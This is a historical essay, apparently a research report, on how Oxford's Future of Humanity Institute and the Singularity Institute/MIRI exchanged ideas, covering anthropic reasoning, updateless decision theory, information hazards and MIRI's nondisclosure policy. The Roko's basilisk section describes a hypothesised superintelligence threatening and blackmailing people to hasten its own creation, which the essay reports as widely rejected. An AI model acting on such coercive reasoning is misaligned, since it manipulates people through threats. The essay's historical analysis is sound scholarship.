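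The programme reflected a difference between the institutes. SI existed because of AI, whereas FHI in 2008 treated AI as one danger among many and still did much of its work on human enhancement. The 2008 invitation gave Yudkowsky an audience of people who studied other catastrophes. FHI did not hold a conference explicitly about AI until January 2011, when it circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees.

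### People with ties to both institutes

Hanson had the longest formal connection to FHI of anyone in this report from outside Oxford. He became a research associate there in about November 2006 and, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, remained one until the institute closed in 2024. He never worked for SI, but he gave its best-known researcher a large audience. MIRI published the two men's debate as a book in 2013, and Hanson's biography in it mentions FHI.

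Shulman was more involved in both institutes. He was on Overcoming Bias's first list of contributors in 2006 and became a regular co-blogger there in 2012. He also worked at SI, where a commenter on *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows* recalled writing papers with him during a summer visit. Because he was also a research associate at FHI and wrote papers with Bostrom, he is one of the people most likely to have carried arguments in both directions.

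Most of the other overlaps came after 2009. Stuart Armstrong joined FHI in September 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to do technical research on AI safety, which had been SI's speciality. In November 2013 FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by MIRI. By May 2016, when ten members of MIRI attended another workshop in Oxford on controlling AI, researchers from the two institutes were working on the same technical problems.

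A formal title is weaker evidence of influence than joint work. Most of SI's listed advisers told Muehlhauser that SI had never consulted them, so being listed may mean only that someone agreed to be named.

### What academic publication gave SI

SI's website was free and fast, but SI alone decided what appeared there. A chapter from Oxford University Press had gone through outside editors, and scholars in other fields could find it beside work on dangers they already took seriously. Such publications also mattered to FHI. Sandberg recalls that its researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, partly because faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. SI had no such panels, so it had less practice in writing for academics.

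The editors were not fully independent judges, though. Bostrom had been arguing with Yudkowsky for a decade and already thought the subject important. His choice of Yudkowsky for two chapters shows that Bostrom respected him, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers or psychologists who did not know Yudkowsky would have thought of the work.

Publication also did little for SI's general reputation. A reader later claimed in a LessWrong comment that essentially no academics believed SI was producing high-quality research, and asked how SI would deal with its reputation for lacking rigour. Karnofsky (2011) told SI's Jasen Murray and others that he found little impressive among its achievements. By "impressive" he meant something that many had tried and few had managed, which does not describe two chapters in a friend's book.

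Some donors began to compare the institutes. Kaj Sotala wrote *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* in September 2011 to help decide which would make better use of his money. FHI had published a report on its achievements for the period, but SI had nothing equivalent, so he assembled its record mostly from its blog. By then FHI was also looking for money on LessWrong. In a comment there, which Sandberg quotes, FHI explained that without enough private funding it had to seek academic grants and do less relevant work in return.

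In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited transcript of a phone call, Skype co-founder and SI donor Jaan Tallinn admitted that he knew little of SI's research output. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was to have pointed out the problem of Friendly AI, which SI was the first group to bring to his attention. He added that AI developers were not necessarily aware of the problem, and quoted a Google developer who had spoken at FHI's conference in Oxford that January.

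## Anthropic reasoning on LessWrong

LessWrong's readers also took up anthropic reasoning, the most technical of the seven ideas. Bostrom set out its main problems in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which grew out of his doctoral dissertation. He wrote the book before he came to Oxford and before FHI existed.

Bostrom's book opens with someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish if smaller fish can slip through the net. Observation selection effects work the same way, except that the filter is the need for an observer. For example, the evolution of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that such life evolves easily on similar planets, because however rare it is, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it arose or descends from people who did. Bostrom imagined using telepathy to ask every civilisation in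 the cosmos whether life had evolved on its home planet. All of them would answer yes, so their answers would not show how rare such civilisations were.

This effect has a limit. If a theory made intelligent life so improbable that it would probably not have arisen anywhere, our existence would count against the theory.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Bostrom named two rules for anthropic reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from your reference class, the observers you count as relevantly like yourself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence that many observers exist.

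Bostrom argued for self-sampling with a thought experiment about a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90 per cent confident that his cell is blue. If every prisoner bets that his cell is blue, ninety of them win.

The two rules give different probabilities when the number of observers is uncertain. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. The table gives the probability you should assign to tails under each rule.

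| Rule | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With self-sampling alone, the beard is evidence for tails, because a black beard was certain on tails and had only an even chance on heads. With self-indication, you start by favouring heads two to one, since heads creates twice as many people. The beard then brings you back to even odds.

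The answer under SSA also depends on who belongs to the reference class. If heads had put a rock in the second room instead of a man, you would have learned nothing by finding that you were the man, because you could never have been the rock. Bostrom thought it was much less clear whether to include a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal or a superintelligent computer.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter was the first to notice that anthropic reasoning has alarming implications for humanity, but he did not publish the argument. The philosopher John Leslie, whose estimate of extinction risk Bostrom later quoted, was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989.

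About 60 billion people had been born by the start of this century. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that both totals seem equally likely before you consider your birth rank, which is roughly 60 billion. Under self-sampling, your chance of having your exact birth rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. Your rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if the total is small. Even odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total, a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

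In Bostrom's example, the chance of the smaller total starts at only 5 per cent, and the argument raises it to about 98 per cent. But someone who started out confident enough of a long future would remain fairly confident afterwards. Even with the smaller total, the remaining 140 billion people would take more than 900 years to be born at 150 million births a year. Leslie saw the argument as a reason for more caution, since people can still act to reduce the risks.

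The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a simpler version of the doomsday argument in 1993 that left out prior probabilities. He assumed that we observe a thing at a random point in its lifetime, and so predicted with 95 per cent confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more people would be born. Bostrom objected that this ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist on his way to blow up Stonehenge with a truck full of explosives should not predict the monument's future from its age.

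A common objection is that a Cro-Magnon could have used the same reasoning and would have been wrong. That is true, but any method that assumes its user is typical will mislead the few people who are not. If everyone who ever lives uses it, most of them will be right.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the shift completely. There are a thousand times as many observers in a total of 200 trillion people as in 200 billion, so under SIA your existence favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank favours the smaller total by the same factor, so the odds return to even, where they started. The philosopher Dennis Dieks made a similar objection in 1992.

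Bostrom rejected this solution because of SIA's other implications. In his best-known example, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the two theories. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. SIA also implies that our existence alone should make us certain that the universe is infinite.

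Bostrom did not accept the doomsday argument either. In his final theory he applied self-sampling to brief "observer-moments" rather than whole lives, and allowed the reference class to vary with the situation of the person reasoning. The doomsday argument needs a reference class that includes roughly everyone who will ever live, and this theory does not force us to adopt one. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, again maintained that one can consistently reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. However, the choice of reference class can look arbitrary, and Bostrom allowed that it might be partly subjective.

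Others looked for a rule that needs no reference class. Radford Neal, a statistician in Toronto with no connection to FHI, proposed one in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Under his rule, one takes account of everything one knows about the world, including private memories, except facts of the form "this is me" or "it is now".

### The simulation argument

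Bostrom's most famous argument of this type concerns computer simulations. He published it in 2003, and its conclusion is that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
- Almost none of the civilisations that could run such simulations choose to run many of them.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

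The argument combines simple arithmetic with a step much like self-sampling. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that gain the ability to simulate histories, and N the average number of histories each of these simulates. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who are simulated is fN / (fN + 1). If only one civilisation in a hundred gains the ability, but each of those runs a million simulations, then fN is 10,000 and all but about one person in 10,000 is simulated. Someone who can't tell whether they are simulated should then conclude that they probably are. Avoiding this conclusion requires holding that f or N is very small, which gives the other two possibilities, or denying that simulated people would be conscious.

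The argument does not establish which of the three is true, but Bostrom thought the third likely enough to include in his 2002 list of ways intelligent life might suddenly end. He placed "we're living in a simulation and it gets shut down" third in his rough order of probability, just above badly programmed superintelligence. He knew some readers would find this frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave the danger out when no one had refuted the argument.

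### Sleeping Beauty and the lottery

Much of the discussion on LessWrong started from a smaller puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga had made famous in 2000. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she does not know which day it is, and the question is how confident she should be that the coin landed heads.

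"Halfers" say Sleeping Beauty should assign a probability of 1/2 to the coin having landed heads, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and so learns nothing new by waking. "Thirders" say 1/3, because she can't distinguish between three possible awakenings and only one of them follows heads. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives the halfers' answer, and the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the thirders'. Bostrom argued against both views and proposed a hybrid in a 2007 paper, according to his annotated list, *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*.

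In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky took up a harder case, which another LessWrong post, *Eliezer's Anthropic Trilemma*, reproduces. In it, you are a computer program that has bought a ticket in a billion-to-one lottery. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience winning, and then merges them back into one. If you lose, you wake up as usual. Because a trillion copies experience winning, you seem a thousand times likelier to wake up a winner than a loser, despite the odds against winning.

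One response is to accept that people could make themselves experience winning the lottery by arranging to be copied. Another is that a person should expect to have won five seconds after waking but to have lost at fifteen seconds, once the copies have merged. This breaks an ordinary rule of probability, since someone who has won at five seconds is sure to have won at fifteen. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept this too. The last response is to deny that anyone can meaningfully expect to be themselves in five seconds, rather than Britney Spears.

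### From what to believe to what to do

Some LessWrong contributors concluded that probability was the wrong thing to ask about. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, came up with what is now called updateless decision theory while trying to make sense of anthropic reasoning. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August 2009. In it, he asked readers to imagine being an AI that has its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output.

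An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, then picks the best action. An updateless agent instead chooses a complete policy. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the chosen policy as the best mapping from observations to actions across all the ways the world might be.

The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov had posed on LessWrong that March. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that updates on this fact sees nothing to gain by paying. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy anyone would want before the toss, which gains $4,950 on average.

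Under updateless decision theory (UDT), Sleeping Beauty can act as though there were no fact about which day it is. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts it, "You're all your copies at once." She only needs to choose the policy that works best for all of them.

Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had just hired, developed this approach for anthropic problems. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, supposed that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At what price x should she buy? If she wants to make as much money as possible for some cause, she counts her gains twice on tails, because she will buy twice. Her expected profit is

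½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound, just as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average profit of her waking selves, her expected profit is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than 50 pence, like a halfer. Both versions of her agree that the coin was fair. They differ only in how they value what happens to their copies.

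Armstrong also showed why Sleeping Beauty's bets cannot settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. A halfer who takes into account that her other self will make the same choice will generally buy bets at the same prices as a thirder who ignores this.

He treated the doomsday argument similarly. Suppose two independent events are equally likely, and one would ensure humanity's long survival while the other has no effect on it. You can choose a coupon that pays £1 if the first event happens or one that pays £1 if the second does. Someone who cares about average welfare will choose the second, because a pound adds less to the average in a larger population. If each event has a 50% chance, and the total number of people would be 200 trillion with long survival and 200 billion without it, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to that person. Such a person seems to be betting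 on doom but has no unusual belief about its probability.

The updateless approach works well for bets, but it moves the difficulty from probability to the utility function, which describes what the agent values. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* credits this point to Dai. Beauty now has to decide how much she cares about a copy whose life she won't remember, and there is no agreed answer to that either. It is also hard to believe that only values are at stake. Someone who went through the copying experiment many times would remember a particular sequence of wins and losses, and it seems reasonable to ask beforehand what that sequence will look like.

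By this point, Oxford philosophers and the LessWrong community had taken ideas from each other. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and took SSA, SIA and the presumptuous philosopher from Bostrom, although he redefined SIA to match later usage. He called his theory the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, which came from LessWrong, and he thanked people at FHI and MIRI and the LessWrong community.

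### What evolution says about building AI

Shulman, then at SI, wrote a paper with Bostrom that applied anthropic reasoning to AI forecasts. A LessWrong announcement, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know about SI's recent work.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) examines an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that human engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence before long, because they have foresight and evolution did it without any. But even if only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever produced human-level intelligence, its inhabitants would look back on a successful evolutionary history, just as we do. We therefore cannot infer from our own evolution alone whether intelligence evolves easily or only with extraordinary luck.

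How much this matters depends on which assumption we accept. Under SIA, we should favour the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers. This saves the argument with almost no evidence, which some people will find as presumptuous as the philosopher in Bostrom's thought experiment. Under the main alternatives to SIA, we have to examine the history of life for events that the selection effect does not explain.

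Observers like us must have human ancestors, but they need not share a planet with clever octopuses, so the intelligence of other animals can be evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman noted in slides hosted by MIRI that octopuses, crows and elephants all developed considerable intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. That much intelligence therefore seems fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. This leaves open whether the last step to human-level intelligence is hard, or whether the ancestor's brain was itself a lucky and unusually extensible design.

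Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, on these assumptions, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many particular ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, so evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

Shulman and Bostrom also asked whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They estimated, erring on the high side, that the world's insects have about 10<sup>24</sup> neurons and all its animals about 10<sup>25</sup>. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons had to be. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. Computers had recently become ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century at that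 rate would multiply their power by about 10<sup>15</sup>, barely reaching the bottom of the range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or 25.

The paper therefore weakened an argument for expecting AI soon but did not predict when AI would arrive. Some later forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra in her work on "biological anchors", used evolution to set an upper limit on the computing power AI might need. They mostly gave selection effects little attention.

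### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same idea to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They argued that people tend to underestimate any danger that could have prevented them from existing, because nobody lives on the planets where it did. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

The table uses invented figures to compare a dangerous universe, where half of all planets suffer a certain kind of disaster, with a safer one, where a tenth do. In both, nine in ten of these disasters prevent observers from ever evolving.

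| Out of 100 planets | Dangerous universe | Safer universe |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 50 | 90 |
| Disaster, but observers evolve | 5 | 1 |
| Disaster, and no observers evolve | 45 | 9 |

In the dangerous universe, observers evolve on 55 planets, and only five of these (9 per cent) have a disaster in their past. Scientists who took this as the true rate would badly underestimate the risk, which is 50 per cent. Most observers in both universes also have a clean record (91 per cent and 99 per cent), so it seems to be almost no evidence of which universe they are in.

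Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued in 2024 that the historical record is not biased in this way. Our existence is itself evidence for the safer universe, because fewer planets produce observers in the dangerous one. The calculation that produces the shadow leaves this evidence out, because it takes our existence as given and considers only what our record should look like. In the same table, the safer universe contains 90 planets with observers and a clean record, and the dangerous one contains 50. Someone who ignored selection effects and treated the clean record as ordinary evidence would get the same odds of 90 to 50.

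Someone who accepts SIA will count the planets this way. Someone who accepts SSA will do the same if Earth is the only planet that could have produced observers, because Bostrom held that our existence is evidence against theories on which there would probably be no observers. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued on LessWrong in 2023 that SSA does not support the anthropic shadow either. The argument for it still applies mainly to people who accept SSA and think the universe is so large that observers were bound to arise somewhere. For them, a past without catastrophes is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

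### Other sources, and the effect on SI

Much of this work began outside Oxford. Carter, Leslie and Elga had no institutional tie to FHI, and two other important sources also predate it.

Dai started the everything-list, a mailing list, in 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, everyone has copies in many places, so the list's members had to think about what a person with copies should expect. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai posted there from 1998 to 2010 and joined LessWrong only in 2009. He had been working on these problems for over ten years when he proposed the updateless approach. He had also posted to the Extropians list since 1997, so he had some contact with Bostrom's circle throughout.

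In the 1990s Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for the improbable step between lifeless matter and a visible civilisation. Bostrom based his 2002 argument from the empty sky on this step. In 2010 Katja Grace, who later ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, combined the filter with SIA. Under SIA, our existence favours hypotheses on which many civilisations reach our stage. If none of them becomes visible, most must fail later. Grace therefore argued that the filter is probably ahead of us.

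A donor who accepted all three anthropic arguments would have more reason to worry about extinction but no particular reason to give to SI, because the arguments fit AI badly. A superintelligence that killed its makers could then spread through space, and astronomers elsewhere should see the results. The empty sky is therefore better evidence for some danger that leaves nothing behind. The doomsday argument raises the probability of an early end without indicating a cause. The anthropic shadow concerns dangers with a long natural history, which AI does not have.

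SI based its public case on what a self-improving machine would do, and Yudkowsky attributed his change of course in 2002 to what he had learned about optimisation. Neither depends on SSA, SIA or the simulation argument. Anthropic reasoning had more effect on SI's research. An AI can be copied, paused and restarted, so it could actually face Sleeping Beauty's problem. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes getting this kind of decision right as critical for safe AI, because a system whose choices are inconsistent over time has a reason to modify itself. MIRI made decision theory one of its main research subjects and in 2017 published a report on "functional decision theory", a close relative of Dai's proposal. Its researchers had other reasons to study the subject besides anthropics, including older puzzles about agents that predict one another.

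## Information hazards and the practice of withholding ideas

LessWrong's interest in decision theory also led to its best-known attempt to suppress an idea. In July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post because he thought ideas of its kind might harm readers. People now call such an idea an "information hazard", which is Bostrom's term, or an "infohazard" for short. The concept can be called an Oxford one because Bostrom wrote about it as FHI's director, whereas he had named existential risk and the singleton before FHI existed.

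### The definition and its date

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2009) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information because its harm is often obvious. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. He also left out commands, so a dictator's order to invade is not an information hazard.

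Bostrom observed that nearly everyone accepts ignorance in particular cases, though hardly anyone defends it in general. Courts keep some facts from juries, companies keep trade secrets, and doctors running a drug trial do not tell patients who is getting the placebo. Bostrom wanted a vocabulary for the less familiar cases.

The Internet Archive saved this version, numbered "Draft 1.11", on 22 December 2009. The number suggests earlier drafts, one of which may already have been public. The definition was therefore public at least seven months before Yudkowsky deleted the post. The final version, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011), appeared in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* after the deletion, with an identical abstract.

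### How dangerous information travels

Bostrom first classified information hazards by how the information passes from one person to another.

| Mode | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already known | Public concern about viral attacks, which suggests to an enemy that viruses make good weapons |
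| Template | A model that people copy | A bad role model |
| Signaling | What an action reveals about the person who does it | Scholars avoid an important subject because working on it would make them look like cranks |
| Evocation | The way someone presents the information | A vivid description stirs up feelings that a dry account would not |

Information can be dangerous even after publication because drawing attention to it can increase risk, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods, most of which work badly, and defenders who publicly focus on their worst vulnerabilities help him find the ones that work. Bostrom saw that this could apply to his own field, since a person who studies existential risk may have a good idea and be tempted to share it. He still liked to believe that such research reduces risk on balance.

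Bostrom warned that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### What the information does

Bostrom's second classification sorts information hazards by effect. Its first class, adversarial risks, covers information that strengthens an enemy or competitor, as well as cases where people are worse off for knowing something themselves. Blackmail, for instance, cannot work until the victim learns of the threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly blindfolds himself can win, because he can no longer judge when to swerve and his opponent has to give way. Bostrom called the danger of losing this kind of advantage a commitment hazard.

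Information can also damage markets and social norms. In one of his examples, hundreds of drivers on their way to a music festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of guessing the right way. If the first two cars turn the same way, the third driver does better to follow them than to trust his own guess, and so does everyone behind him. The first two drivers have a one in nine chance of both being wrong, and then the whole queue gets lost. If thick fog kept drivers from seeing the car in front, about two thirds of them would almost certainly arrive.

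Other hazards depend on errors people already make. Suppose Bob believes that he must do whatever a certain scripture commands, and does not know that it commands people to drink sea water. Telling him about this command gives him true information that may make him ill. Bostrom called this an ideological hazard. He also wrote, citing Yudkowsky, that knowledge of human biases can lead people further into error by giving them clever arguments against unwelcome facts.

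Some information harms people simply because they know it. A viewer may learn the end of a film too soon, or a dying mother may learn that her son has been killed in a war. Bostrom's last two classes of information hazard cover computer systems, which can fail or serve a bad purpose, and scientific development. Physicists who studied the atom out of curiosity helped make possible the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom thought that biology and AI might pose similar dangers, and that his own generation could no longer claim not to know the risks.

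Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his typology is not a guide to what to withhold. He described two possible policies. One is to decide more carefully which research to promote and which to discourage, and to involve people from outside each field because scholars are biased in favour of their own. The other is to defend free inquiry without exceptions, on the ground that exceptions would weaken a valuable norm of honesty. He did not choose between them, but he thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it.

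### The post that Yudkowsky deleted

The post, by a user named Roko, used two of Bostrom's older terms. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the post suggested that a future "singleton" might punish people who had known about "existential risks" but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligence that would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes. He argued that such a machine would want to exist as soon as possible and might use threats to speed up its creation.

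Normally nobody would fear such a threat, because a machine gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before it existed. But Yudkowsky had proposed a decision theory under which two agents that understand each other well enough can cooperate without contact. Roko reasoned that an agent able to keep a promise in this way could also carry out a threat. People who had thought about the machine in detail would be most exposed, so publishing the argument would put readers at risk.

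Commenters generally rejected this argument. The machine would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. Yudkowsky later added that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future superintelligence to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. Others also have little reason to threaten an agent known never to give in.

Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment calling Roko an idiot. He said he was banning the post to keep it from giving people "horrible nightmares" or giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. Roko had reported that someone at SI was already having such nightmares. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could think about such a superintelligence in enough detail for the blackmail to work, but he wanted to be "EXTREMELY CONSERVATIVE". He deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site for several years.

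Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had feared that some unknown variant of it might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. He also admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled". This account calls for caution because he gave it after years of ridicule, but his doubts in 2010 about whether the threat could work support it. Outsiders still had good reason to misunderstand him, because he had also written that one has to be really clever "to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought".

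Yudkowsky's 2010 comment does not use Bostrom's term "information hazard". He used "infohazards" in later explanations, and LessWrong's own account, also written later, describes the ban as part of a general policy on "potential information hazards". Bostrom's draft, which predates the deletion, already had a suitable category, since Roko's argument was about a blackmailer who has power only over people who have heard of him. Yudkowsky may have read the draft, but nothing he wrote at the time shows that he relied on it.

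Yudkowsky's rule was also broader than Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. If Roko's argument was false, it was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, regardless of how many nightmares it caused. Yudkowsky wanted to keep ideas off the site if they might turn out to be dangerous and had no compensating benefit. This is reasonable when an idea really has no benefit, but whoever judges this may be wrong, and a ban prevents others from correcting the mistake.

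The ban made people curious, much as Bostrom's remark about clumsy suppression would suggest. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. Its editors struggled to follow Roko's reasoning and took his post as support for Yudkowsky's AI programme. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned Roko's argument, and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many people came to believe that LessWrong's users accepted the argument, and while the ban was in force, users could not easily explain on the site why they rejected it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* later tried to correct the mistake on LessWrong.

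### Science fiction and the word "infohazard"

The name "basilisk" comes from David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), in which a basilisk is an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* reports that a commenter on the original post noticed the similarity to Langford's story. For some months people commonly called the post "the Forbidden Post", until another user named it Roko's basilisk in early 2011. Yudkowsky later used the same story to defend himself. Its villains spray the image on walls and its heroes try to remove it, and he thought it was obvious that a moderator should imitate the heroes.

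Online horror writers use the idea too. Wikipedia's article *Information hazard* refers readers to the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project in which dangerous information is a common device. This shows that the theme was popular, but not who first shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard". Bostrom did not claim to have invented the theme. He mentioned the myth of Medusa and a real case from 1997, in which a flashing scene in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance.

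The LessWrong community traced the concept to Bostrom. The AI Alignment Forum treats "infohazard" as an abbreviation of his term and cites his paper, and LessWrong Wiki's *Information hazard* reproduces his typology. So he is the most likely source of the term as LessWrong used it, though someone else may have coined the short form independently.

Fiction probably had more influence than Bostrom on what people imagine when they hear the term "information hazard." A basilisk harms whoever looks at it, whereas the gravest dangers on Bostrom's list come from information that helps someone harm others, such as the design of a weapon. *What are information hazards*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, aims to clear up misunderstandings of the concept and repeats Bostrom's point that the term covers only true information.

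### MIRI closes its research

MIRI decided to keep most of its research private because publishing it might harm others. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in November 2018 in MIRI's *2018 Update*. Research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

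The policy applied mainly to research that MIRI had started the year before. The researchers wanted new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than the usual machine learning methods. Soares called the purpose "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

Soares feared that MIRI's discoveries might also help people build more powerful AI, and compared two branches of mathematics to explain why. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so publishing discoveries of that kind might speed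 up the development of dangerous machines. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind a new insight would be, he favoured long delays before publication.

He accepted that this mattered less if powerful AI was very close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how others built it. But people at MIRI disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was close.

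Soares gave other reasons that had little to do with dangerous knowledge. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced their contents to a few equations. Researchers also said that they avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish and thought more freely at closed retreats, though Soares mentioned no measurement of their output.

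His explanation of the policy does not use the phrase "information hazard", but it does mention differential technological development, another of Bostrom's terms. The reasoning closely fits what Bostrom called idea hazards and development hazards. Some of the caution was older than the policy. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, one of its mathematical results, was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Bostrom's paper may have encouraged such habits, but MIRI never gave it as a reason for the policy.

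### What became of the policy

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. Most of MIRI's other work was also private by default, and MIRI warned readers that its published work was unrepresentative of the whole.

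In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines more intelligent than people, and it planned to explain its reasons openly to a wide audience. It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally ended the rule on private research, but the rule mattered less once research was no longer the main activity.

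### FHI's application to biotechnology

FHI's researchers applied the concept mainly to biology. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and colleagues, most of them at FHI, argued that security rules designed to control dangerous materials are poorly suited to dangerous information, because a laboratory can lock up a virus but not a published sequence or method, which is available to everyone.

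Lewis and colleagues examined several disputed cases, including an Australian experiment that unexpectedly made mousepox far deadlier and research that made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. In both cases the argument about publication reached its peak after scientists had done the work. Lewis and colleagues recommended that researchers consider the danger before they start, and then ask how much a result would help well-meaning people compared with malicious ones. They advised those who disclose a result to choose the way that puts malicious users at the greatest disadvantage.

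This advice goes further than Bostrom's typology because it compares benefits with harms. It is also easier to follow in biology than in MIRI's field, because biologists can often say what a particular pathogen might do, whereas Soares worried about ideas whose uses might not become clear for years.

### Secrecy and mistakes

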